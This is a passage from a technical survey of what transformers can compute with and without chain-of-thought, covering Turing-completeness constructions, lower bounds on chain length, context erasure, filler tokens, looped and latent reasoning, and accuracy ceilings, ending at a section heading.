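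Both proofs use hard attention, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Multiplying the scores by a large constant concentrates the weight on the best match, but the constant needed depends on the gap between the best score and the next best. In the layer-norm hash, the score for cells 99 and 100 is only about 5 billionths below a perfect match, so the scores would have to be about a billion times larger for softmax to separate the two. This factor grows with the length of the tape, so no single set of model weights works for every length. Rounding is also a problem, because in the standard 32-bit format the score for these two cells rounds to exactly 1, the same as a perfect match.

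Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, gave the first proof for softmax attention by avoiding such lookups. When all scores are equal, softmax takes an exact average, so it can count. They therefore imitate a *counter machine*, which has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Minsky showed in the 1960s that these simple machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

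Parity shows how this works. The counter starts at the number of 1s in the input. While it is above zero, the model writes a token that stands for "subtract 2", and when it reaches exactly zero, the model writes "accept". It computes the counter at every step as

(number of 1s in the input) − 2 × (number of "subtract 2" tokens so far)

For the string 1,0,1,1,0,0,1,0, the counter goes from 4 to 2 to 0, and the model accepts the string. If the string had three 1s, the counter would go from 3 to 1 to −1, where neither rule applies, and the model would reject it.

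Counting ignores order, so this method can't recognise palindromes, for example. Jiang and colleagues solve this by adding a fixed term to the attention scores that depends on the positions of the two tokens. The model first writes dummy tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. It can then run the counter machine on that number. The same position term works for every program, but for an input of 20 letters, the text has to reach more than two million tokens before the simulation starts. Counter machines can also take exponentially more steps than Turing machines. The theorem establishes what softmax transformers can compute in principle, but it doesn't show that they can solve every problem in P with polynomially many tokens.

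Brösamle and Eckstein remove the slowdown by letting the model's depth and width grow as the logarithm of the number of steps. They write cell numbers in binary, with one bit per entry and −1 in place of 0. A single wrong bit then lowers the raw matching score by 2, however large the numbers are, so moderate weights are enough to make softmax behave like hard attention. One attention layer can no longer find both the head position and the latest visit, so the model finds them over many layers, using binary search for the latest visit. They estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

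In the table below, based on their comparison, t is the number of Turing machine steps that the model has to handle:

| Construction | Attention | Size of the model | Bits per number | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Fixed | O(log t) | O(t) |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Fixed | O(log t) | O(t) |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax with rounding | Fixed depth, width O(log t), wiring for each length | Constant | O(t log t) |
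| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | O(t) | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax with rounding | Depth and width O(log t) | O(log log t) | O(t) |

No construction in the table combines softmax attention, a fixed model and O(t) tokens. To see which resource matters in practice, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve hard Sudokus by writing out a backtracking search. Six-layer models trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This is only one task, but it suggests that the fixed-size constructions, which handle longer chains only by increasing precision, are a poor guide to what a trained model lacks.

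### Extra computation or extra labels?

All these constructions use hand-chosen weights. Experiments can show whether training finds weights that work, but comparing models with and without a chain can be misleading because the model trained on chains gets a correct label for every step, while the other gets only the final answer. The first model could do better simply because it has more information about the rule.

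Li and colleagues therefore added a third condition, which they call "hint". Take the task of adding 3, 5 and 6 modulo 7, where the running totals are 3, 1 and 0:

| Condition | What the model can read | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 5, 6 | 0, the answer |
| Hint | 3, 5, 6 | 3 after the first number, 1 after the second, 0 after the third |
| Chain | 3, 5, 6 and the totals so far | 3, then 1, then 0 |

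The hint and chain conditions provide the same labels. But in the hint condition the model never reads a total back, so it has to compute each one from the input in a single pass. If extra labels were the whole explanation, the model should do equally well in both conditions.

The researchers compared the conditions on four tasks. They used transformers with vectors of length 512 and varied the depth, training for up to a million updates on 64 new examples each. Hints always improved on the base condition, so the extra labels do help. How much the chain added depended on the task:

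- **Modular addition.** Constant-depth transformers at log precision can solve this task in one pass. Shallow models did well with hints at moderate lengths, but the chain did much better on long inputs.
- **Composing rearrangements of five objects.** Only the chain worked well. With hints alone, the models mostly did no better than guessing.
- **Iterated squaring.** The model squares a number again and again and keeps the remainder modulo a prime. Starting from 3 modulo 7, this gives 2, then 4, then 2. With a chain, a single layer was enough. Without one, the task was hard to learn.
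- **Evaluating a circuit.** The model reads a random circuit, gate by gate, and has to give the output of the last gate. This is among the hardest problems in P, and the chain again brought a large improvement, especially for shallow models.

The belief that iterated squaring has no parallel shortcut comes from cryptography, where it applies under technical conditions that this version of the task doesn't fully meet. The chain's advantage in accuracy is also more impressive because the chain condition was scored more strictly. The model had to predict every token of the chain correctly, while in the base and hint conditions only the final answer had to be right.

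The hint condition rules out extra labels as the full explanation, but it doesn't prove that the other models couldn't express the solution. A chain also changes what the model has to learn, because each step becomes a simple function of a few visible tokens. This seems to matter too, since the chain helped even on modular addition, which has a constant-depth solution. On the other tasks, limits on expressivity and difficulties in training may both contribute, and the experiment doesn't show how much each does.

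Feng and colleagues tested transformers on arithmetic, linear equations, edit distance and the longest increasing subsequence (the longest rising sequence you can get by deleting numbers from a list). They trained on a million examples at each of three difficulty levels per task. Three-layer transformers that wrote out a chain of thought were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, even with up to five layers, and did worse as the problems grew. The chains for linear equations with five unknowns were about 500 tokens long, so a model that gets 99% of them entirely right can make only about one mistake in 50,000 tokens.

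This comparison has no hint condition, so part of the gap could come from the extra labels. It does show that training can find solutions at least as compact as the theoretical ones, since three layers were enough where the proofs use four or five. The theory's assumptions were also stricter than necessary. On the increasing subsequence task, the models learned a rule that lets an entry depend on all earlier entries, which the theorem doesn't allow.

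The models also tolerated flawed training data. For arithmetic with ten operators, Feng and colleagues deleted 30% of the intermediate steps and replaced one token in 30% of the remaining steps. Accuracy fell from 100% to 95.8%. In a separate test, a model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well with 16 to 18.

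## How many steps does a problem need?

A transformer can solve every problem in P if it writes polynomially many intermediate tokens, but only problems in TC0 if it writes none. Both n and n¹⁰ are polynomials, though, and users pay for every token. So it matters which additional problems a transformer can solve at each chain length, and how short the chain can be for a given problem.

### A logarithmic number of steps

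Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, intermediate tokens, each a 0 or a 1. Only 1,024 such chains exist, so a circuit can test them all at once. For each candidate chain, it runs 11 copies of the forward pass in parallel. The first copy computes the token the model would write after the input alone, the second computes the token it would write after the input and the candidate's first token, and so on, until the last computes the answer. Exactly one candidate matches the computed tokens at all 10 intermediate positions, and the circuit outputs that candidate's answer.

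The copies can run in parallel because the candidate supplies all the earlier tokens, so the circuit is only slightly deeper than a single forward pass. Its size grows by a factor of 2^T, which is n^c when T = c log₂ n. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a transformer with O(log n) steps stays within TC0 at log precision and AC0 at constant precision. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved a weaker bound, the class L, and adopted the tighter one in their later paper.

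The conclusion still holds with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^47 chains of length 10, or roughly n^15.6, which is still polynomial. The argument fails only if the vocabulary grows with the input. So with a fixed vocabulary, any problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n.

Written steps are weaker than layers in one respect. A transformer with O(log n) layers can track the order of five objects through n swaps, but one with O(log n) written steps can't if TC0 and NC1 differ. An extra layer updates the vectors at every position, while an extra token adds only a few bits.

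Chen and colleagues proved that a short chain can still help a model of a given size apply L functions in a row. This doesn't contradict the enumeration argument, because the circuit in that argument may be far larger than the model it simulates.

### Linear and polynomial chains

For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal compare transformers with Turing machines. Let CoT(T) be the problems that transformers solve with O(T) written tokens, TIME(T) those that a Turing machine solves in O(T) steps, and SPACE(T) those it solves with O(T) tape cells. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Leaving out logarithmic factors in the second time bound,

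TIME(T) ⊆ CoT(T) ⊆ TIME(T² + n²)

CoT(T) ⊆ SPACE(T + log n)

The first containment holds because a transformer can imitate one machine step per token. The second holds because a program can run the transformer in about (n + T)² operations, comparing each of the n + T tokens with all the earlier ones. The memory bound is lower because the program can store just the tokens and recompute the vectors as needed.

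| Written tokens | What transformers can solve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None, or O(log n) | Problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| O(n) | All regular languages and everything else in linear time | About quadratic time, and linear memory |
| Polynomial in n | Everything in P | P |

The first row allows vectors of polynomial length and different weights for each input length, while the other two use one fixed model with averaging hard attention and log precision.

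In the linear row, context-free languages fall between what transformers can certainly do and what they might do. These languages describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. The fastest known general method for recognising them takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which is more than quadratic time. If linear chains could handle all context-free languages, they would give a faster method.

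### More steps solve more problems

These bounds don't settle whether n² steps can do more than n. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that they can. For every ε > 0 and every well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the second class contains the first and is larger. Even n^1.01 steps therefore solve some problem that O(n) steps do not.

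Hartmanis and Stearns proved a similar theorem for Turing machines in 1965 by *diagonalisation*. They built a machine that reads the description of another machine M, runs M on that description, and outputs the opposite of M's answer. The new machine disagrees with every M that finishes within the time limit, so no such M solves the same problem. The new machine needs only slightly more time than that limit, because a universal machine can run any other machine with little overhead.

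The method is awkward for transformers. One transformer would have to read another's weights as input and carry out its layers and attention heads step by step, and Le and colleagues see no clean way to define this. One can take a detour through Turing machines instead:

CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹)

But this proves only that r⁹ steps are better than r. A more careful analysis lowers the exponent to just above 2. It goes no lower because simulating attention takes quadratic time.

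Le and colleagues close the gap by *padding*, or making the input longer without changing the problem. Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers can solve no more problems in n² steps than in n steps. Take any problem that a transformer can solve in n³ steps, ignoring constant factors. For an input of length 100, that is a million steps. Now add 1,000 stars to the input. The model can ignore them, so it still needs a million steps, but that is now roughly the square of the input length instead of the cube. By the assumption, another transformer can solve the padded problem in about 1,000 steps.

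Another transformer can use this shortcut on the original input. It starts its chain by writing the 1,000 stars, then continues as the fast model does. This takes about 2,000 steps, well below 100² = 10,000, so n³ steps would be no better than n². Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the result from the detour.

The stars would distort every average that a transformer's attention takes over the text, so the construction gives them attention scores low enough that they receive no weight. It also uses position vectors that depend on the length of the input. The theorem applies only when r(n) is at least n, because writing the padding takes steps too. It is still open what happens with shorter chains, and whether r times a power of log r steps can already solve problems that r steps cannot.

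### Lower bounds for particular problems

The hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need long chains, but it doesn't settle whether multiplication or route-finding is among them. A proof that a problem takes a long time on a Turing machine would also rule out short chains, but almost no useful proofs of this kind exist for natural problems in P. Researchers have therefore proved bounds for more restricted models of attention.

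*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. The whole input can influence which position that is, so a single head can compute the AND of a million bits, for example, by looking for a 0 anywhere in the string. The fact that a few heads can't read n bits therefore doesn't by itself show that parity needs many steps.

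The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that attract the heads' attention. With a suitable choice, every vector in the network depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a constant number of further bits then determines the first written token, fixing a few more determines the second, and so on. If T grows more slowly than n, this process determines the whole chain and the answer while most of the input bits can still vary. That is impossible for parity, because changing any one of those bits changes the answer. So T must grow at least in proportion to n.

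The same method gives bounds for other problems, and Amiri and colleagues construct chains that match them, or nearly do:

| Problem | Tokens needed | Chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Ω(n) | Running parities, O(n) |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | Ω(n) | Multiplication by Fourier transform, O(n log n) |
| Median of n numbers | Ω(n) | The lower half in increasing order, O(n) |
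| Whether a path joins two of V points in a network with E one-way links | Ω(E log V) | Breadth-first search, O(E log V) |

Schoolbook multiplication would take about n² tokens for inputs of length n. A regular language needs no chain of thought if it is in AC0, and otherwise needs one whose length grows linearly with the input.

In experiments, the researchers shortened the chains for parity by keeping only every kth running parity. Transformers trained on strings of up to 500 bits succeeded up to about k = 3. This fits the theorem, because a chain of n/3 tokens still grows linearly with n. For the median, the transformers sometimes failed even when the chain kept every second number. The full chains worked on all four problems.

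For the simplest transformers, the number of steps is known exactly. *Rank* measures how much branching a decision tree needs to compute a function. AND has rank 1, because a tree can check the bits one by one and stop at the first 0, while the parity of n bits has rank n. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a one-layer, one-head decoder with hard attention needs exactly as many steps as the function's rank, counting the answer as a step. Applying t functions in a row takes exactly t steps, for suitable input lengths. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) similarly shows that a one-layer model needs at least k tokens to follow k references through a text, unless it is very wide, so a shallow model may need a long chain or great width to replace a deep one.

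### Limited bandwidth

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits the flow of information instead. Its model, the *bounded attention prefix oracle* (BAPO), cuts the text at an arbitrary point and allows only two kinds of information to cross from the first part to the second. One is a summary of *a* bits, computed from the first part alone. The other is a set of *b* individual tokens from the first part, which can be chosen based on the second. A problem is *BAPO-easy* if constant values of *a* and *b* are enough to solve it for every input length and every cut.

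Parity is easy in this sense, since one bit is enough to record whether the first part has an odd number of 1s. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1, is hard. It requires a count of the 1s in the first part, and that count takes more bits as the text gets longer.

The proof uses more than 2^a different first parts, so at least two must have the same summary. Decoy tokens, identical in both texts, attract all the lookups. The second part then receives the same information in both cases, although the correct answers differ. With a chain of thought, each new token allows another b lookups, so the proof needs more decoys. The text has room for enough decoys to keep the two runs identical unless the chain grows at least linearly with n.

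Tomlinson and colleagues prove linear lower bounds on chain length for majority, for finding a path in a network (linear in the number of links), and for deciding whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a given number. But some BAPO-hard problems can be solved with a sublinear chain. For example, if the input is a table that assigns a next entry to each of n entries, following it for √n steps takes only √n tokens. Each token names one of the n entries, so the vocabulary has to grow with n.

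The basic BAPO model can't yield a lower bound above n + 1 tokens for any yes-or-no question, because it limits communication across the cut but allows unlimited computation on each side. Once the model has copied out the input, one side always holds a complete copy and can find the answer alone, even to questions that no program can answer. For realistic upper bounds, the researchers therefore require that a BAPO can also compute the summaries. Under this requirement, the best known chains have O(n log n) tokens for majority, O(n) for matching and O(n²) for paths among n points.

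They also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, on inputs of size 5 to 101. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect at every effort level, and the number of tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On BAPO-easy tasks, both models used far fewer tokens, and their token use often levelled off.

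Linear use doesn't show that a linear number is necessary, since models may write more than they need. To test this more directly, the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to write its reasoning in the answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the matching and path problems, 50 and 100 words closed only part of the gap in accuracy, while 200 words gave near-perfect accuracy even at size 101. On majority, the model often refused to count step by step. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-weight reasoning models on word problems of groups, where a chain of bounded length helps less as the input grows.

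### Why the bounds for parity disagree

Parity is in TC0, and some transformers can compute it in a single pass. Yet with unique hard attention it needs a linear number of steps. Both results are correct, because they concern different kinds of attention:

| Problem | Averaging attention, log precision | Unique hard attention | BAPO with constant bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No steps | Linear | No steps |
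| Majority | No steps | At least linear | At least linear |

A head that averages over the whole string finds the fraction of ones, and later layers can use it to work out the parity or the majority. A unique-hard-attention head reads only one position, so it can't average. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, a forward pass with such heads stays within AC0 even if the model stores numbers with unlimited precision, so the model has to build up the count through written steps. BAPO instead limits the number of bits that can pass from the first part of the input to the rest. The parity of the first part fits into one bit, but a count needs more.

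So the minimum number of steps depends on both the problem and the model. Real transformers use softmax attention, which can average, so the linear bound for parity doesn't strictly apply to them. In practice, they rarely learn to compute parity in one pass on long inputs, but a linear-length chain overcomes this. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic type of attention would allow much shorter chains that transformers can also learn.

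### The cost of a long chain

When a model writes a token, attention compares it with every earlier token. With a short prompt, a chain of T tokens requires about T²/2 comparisons per attention head, which is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 200 million for 20,000. A problem whose chain grows linearly with input length therefore takes at least quadratic work. The model also stores vectors for every token, so memory use grows with T.

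Much of this text is no longer useful. In the Turing machine simulation, for instance, the model keeps its whole list of changes to the tape, but after the five tokens in the earlier example, it needs only the tape's current contents (A, D, E), the machine's state and the head's position.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model discard what it no longer needs. The model writes one marker to open a subtask, another between the working and the result, and a third to close the subtask. A fixed rule then deletes the working and the markers and keeps the result. For example, to compute 12 × 13 + 5, the model could open a subtask, work out 120 + 36 = 156, and close it, leaving only 156 for the next step. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, like function calls in a program.

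Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer can simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s tape cells by writing O(t) tokens in total while keeping at most O(s) in memory. The model can do this by listing changes to the tape and replacing the list with a fresh copy of the tape whenever the list becomes longer than the tape. Each copy takes about s tokens but comes after at least s machine steps, so copying increases the total only by a constant factor.

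Erasing saves the most on problems that take a lot of time but little memory. One example is deciding whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true by trying out values for its variables. With ten variables, erasing reduced the longest text in memory from 151,661 tokens to 649. The number of comparisons per attention head falls from about 11.5 billion to less than 100 million, not counting a little extra work to process the kept results again. With the same architecture and context window, the transformer that erased was 100% accurate, compared with 73% for one with an ordinary chain. A model with 25 million parameters also solved 97% of Einstein's puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which of five houses.

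Erasing saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to write, which can still grow exponentially for these formulas. If the context can hold only polynomially many tokens, a model with an ordinary chain can solve only problems in P. Erasing lets the model keep writing for exponentially many steps, so it can solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory, a class that most experts believe is larger than P.

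The proof for PENCIL assumes hard attention and precision that grows with log s. Brösamle and Eckstein prove a similar result for softmax attention with low precision. The model ends each segment of its chain with a summary and begins the next segment from that summary alone. The required depth and width then grow with the logarithm of the memory the computation uses, instead of the logarithm of its running time. In their Sudoku experiment, small models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably without extra layers.

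Both methods work only if the result or summary contains everything the model will need later. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's erasing rule with an external memory, where the model can store information outside its context.

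## Would blank tokens or hidden states do as well as written steps?

A chain of thought is slow because the model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before. Each written token gives the model another position to compute in, another forward pass, and a message from that pass to all later ones. Researchers have studied several substitutes that change this combination:

| Method | Positions | Passes in sequence | What each pass hands to the next |
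|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | n | 1 | Nothing |
| T blank tokens | n + T | 1 | Nothing |
| T written tokens | n + T | T + 1 | One token |
| T continuous thoughts | n + T | T + 1 | One vector |
| T loops through the layers | n | T | One vector for every position |

A token carries less than 16 bits, while a hidden-state vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits.

### Blank tokens add width

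Blank tokens, also called filler, pause or padding tokens, are symbols without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Because they are fixed in advance, the model can process them all in the same pass as the question. Adding more dots doesn't change the limit of about L dependent operations in that pass.

But the blank positions can work in parallel. Suppose the question is whether any two of 100 numbers add up to a given total. There are 4,950 pairs, so 4,950 blank positions could each test one pair, and the final position could check whether any test succeeded.

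Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. They cannot solve more, because a forward pass over a polynomially longer input is still a TC0 circuit. The proof that they can solve every problem in TC0 uses a classical result that each such problem can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, using AND, OR, NOT and phrases such as "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions".

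The formula "some 1 comes before some 0" has two variables, the position i of the 1 and the position j of the 0. For the string 0110, the construction adds 4² = 16 blank tokens, one for each pair of values. Position 2 holds a 1 and position 4 holds a 0, so the token for i = 2 and j = 4 stores "true". Attention then averages the stored values. If the average is above zero, some pair satisfies the formula, and if it is above one half, most pairs do. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on the input.

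For an input of n tokens, a formula with k variables needs about n^k blank tokens, so three variables and 1,000 input tokens require about a billion. The proof also assumes averaging hard attention and log precision, but the weights are the same for every input length.

This result doesn't prove that padding adds power, since nobody has shown that ordinary transformers at log precision fall short of TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) does prove a gain for transformers with constant precision and vectors whose length grows as log n. With polynomially many pause tokens, these models can solve exactly the problems in AC0. Without pause tokens, circuits of size O(n^k), for one fixed k, can simulate every such model. Some problems in AC0 need larger circuits, so the models can't solve them without pause tokens. This result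 allows different weights for each input length. If one procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, the proof needs a fixed depth and more than polynomially many pause tokens.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. When the final answer was the only label, no version did better than guessing, so they added labels for intermediate values. The model with pause tokens learned to output at successive pauses whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For the string 1,0,1,1, these labels are 1,1,1,0.

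In the standard model without pauses, only the last position can attend to the whole string, so the researchers trained it on running parities as labels instead. The standard model's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. A model in which every position could attend to the whole string, trained on the "at least" labels, was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did better still. Because the standard model had different labels as well as no pauses, comparing it with the pause model doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses. The comparison does show that the extra positions were useless until the training data specified what to compute there.

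### Filler in large models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two large models tested early on, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. They left open whether larger models would benefit from filler, and some newer ones do.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer maths problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 mostly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when a count from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model that measurably benefited from filler or repetition.

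Two studies from July 2026 extend these measurements. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, and Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two open-weight ones. The effect varies widely:

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 47% | 59% | Greenblatt |
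| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53% | 32% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 72% | 82% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Nested arithmetic | 23% | 23% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chained equations | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chained equations | 18% | 36% | Brauer and colleagues |

Baherwani and colleagues tested filler tokens on seven open-weight models. Several improved at multiplication, but none gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic. Written reasoning helps far more. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, a gain of about 45 points, compared with 6 from filler tokens.

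The chained equations show what the model does with the extra positions. A typical problem gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, so the intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Brauer and colleagues decoded the model's internal vectors with its own output layer, which translates a vector into the tokens it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, the earlier values appeared in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers, all at the final position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler computation therefore looks like a single pass spread over more positions, as the theory predicts, although this comparison covers only one task.

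The model also uses what it stores at the dots. The researchers replaced the vectors stored there with those from another problem that had the same arithmetic but a different value for da. The other problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th among all the tokens the model could give as its answer. The model gave that answer in 6% of cases.

However, filler can help even when the model can't use it to work on the question. In one multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, and Qwen3-235B still improved. Filler also changes the positions of later tokens and how attention is distributed, and either change could explain such a gain.

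### Hidden states instead of words

Two other methods, together called *latent thought*, add sequential passes but keep the results as vectors. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the vectors at all positions. *Continuous thought*, also known as Coconut, feeds the vector at the last position back as the next input in place of a token.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare how written steps and hidden states evaluate a circuit. A chain of thought needs about one token per gate. Latent thought, which computes in hidden states, can evaluate all the gates at one level together, so it needs only about one round per level. For the tree that computes the parity of eight bits, a chain of thought takes seven tokens, while latent thought takes three rounds if its vectors are long enough to hold the results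 of a whole level.

Let TC^k be the problems that circuits with majority gates solve in polynomial size and depth O((log n)^k), so that TC^0 is the familiar TC0. At log precision, with polynomially long vectors and k at least 1, Xu and Sato prove that

latent thought with (log n)^k rounds = TC^k

chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens ⊆ TC^(k−1)

The bound for written steps holds because log n tokens add no power beyond TC0. The proof splits (log n)^k tokens into (log n)^(k−1) blocks of log n tokens and replaces each block with a constant-depth circuit. Latent thought is therefore strictly stronger than written steps for the same number of steps if TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

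Merrill and Sabharwal get the same power from one fixed model by combining blank tokens, which provide width, with loops, which provide depth. With polynomially many blanks and (log n)^k loops, the model solves exactly the problems in TC^k. With log n loops, for example, it can recognise context-free languages.

Xu and Sato also trained looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut, and compared them with models that wrote chains:

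| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem of a group, 64 elements | 100% with 6 rounds | 100% with 32 tokens, 0.8% with 16 |
| Path in a network of size 32 | 99% with 6 rounds | 100% with 64 tokens, 88% with 32 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99% with 4 rounds | 83% with 64 tokens |
| Edit distance | 91% with 8 rounds | 95% with 64 tokens |

A round of the loop takes more computation than writing a token, because the loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while a chain computes only those at the new position and reuses the rest. Xu and Sato argue that the two steps nevertheless take comparable time, since writing a token leaves much of the hardware idle while it waits for data from memory.

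### Where sampling helps

Written steps have an advantage when the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose a model has to estimate how many of the roughly one million settings of 20 yes-or-no variables satisfy a logical formula. It can write down 1,000 random settings, check each one, and count how many satisfy the formula. If 130 do, it estimates that 13% of all settings do. In Xu and Sato's definition of latent thought, the hidden steps involve no random choices, so a model that uses them can't sample settings this way before it starts its answer.

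They prove that sampled chains can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot approximate even in polynomially many rounds. The proof assumes that some counting problems have fast randomised approximation methods but no fast deterministic ones. This assumption is less secure than the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, because many complexity theorists expect that fast randomised algorithms can always be replaced by deterministic ones that are not much slower. If a sufficiently general version of that is true, the assumption is false.

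Chains still have a practical advantage, because for some counting problems only randomised methods are known. In the experiments, chains produced better estimates of such counts than the looped model did, and they covered the possibilities more evenly when picking a random valid colouring of a network. The advantage comes from randomness rather than from words, so the theorem doesn't apply to a latent model that receives random numbers at each step.

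### The ceiling of a task

These results compare what the best possible models of each kind can do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues ask instead what any given model, however it was trained, can still do without the content of its chain. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. More exactly, for depth d and size n^s,

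ceiling(d, s) = the highest probability, over all such circuits C, that C(x) is correct

The circuits may use random bits and majority gates. The constants d and s must be the same for every n, because for any single n a large enough circuit could store every answer.

The central lemma is that a constant number of forward passes is still a constant-depth circuit. If one pass takes depth 640, three passes take depth 1,920 plus a small amount for choosing the tokens in between, however long the input is. No procedure of this kind can beat the ceiling. For some tasks, the ceiling is known if TC0 and NC1 differ:

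| Task, with random inputs | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| Composing any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects (S5) | 1/120 | About 1/60 |
| Composing the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce (A5) | 1/60 | About 1/60 |

For S5, a circuit can work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the answers. For A5, there is no such shortcut. The proof disguises the input. Given rearrangements g₁, …, gₙ, choose random ones h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ, where h⁻¹ undoes h. In the product, neighbouring hs cancel, which leaves

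h₀⁻¹ (g₁ g₂ ⋯ gₙ) hₙ

The original answer is easy to recover from this, and the disguised sequence is completely random. So if a circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random sequences, we could run it on many disguised copies of any particular sequence and find the correct answer by comparing its answers with its usual pattern of errors. That would put the word problem in TC0 and contradict the conjecture. At constant precision, parity can replace the word problem without any conjecture, and accuracy is capped barely above 50%.

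### Necessity, Depth and Locality

The lemma leads to three theorems. *Necessity* covers the case where a model writes its chain, but the chain is then replaced by something independent of it, such as filler, random tokens or copies of the question. The passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer. The answer now comes from a constant-depth procedure that produces the replacement and one final pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. On A5, accuracy drops to chance for long inputs.

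*Depth* concerns attempts to produce the chain more cheaply. Suppose a constant-depth circuit tries to imitate the model's chains. Let η be the average distance between its distribution of chains and the model's, where 0 means that they are identical and 1 means that they never overlap. Then

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

Replacing the real chain with the imitation can reduce accuracy by at most η, but by the Necessity result, accuracy must then fall to the ceiling or below. If a model is 90% accurate on long A5 problems, η must be at least about 0.88. So no training method can compress such a chain into a constant number of tokens. The same limit applies to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds, if the number of rounds is fixed.

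According to *Locality*, the model must finish all the serial work by the time the chain ends. Only one forward pass remains after that, so a constant-depth circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain.

The proofs give the same bounds if the passes exchange vectors with polynomially many entries at log precision instead of tokens. A constant number of loops or continuous thoughts therefore cannot exceed those bounds either. Larger messages may reduce the number of steps a task needs, as they do for log-depth problems, but on tasks like A5 that number must still grow with the input length.

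### Tests on A5

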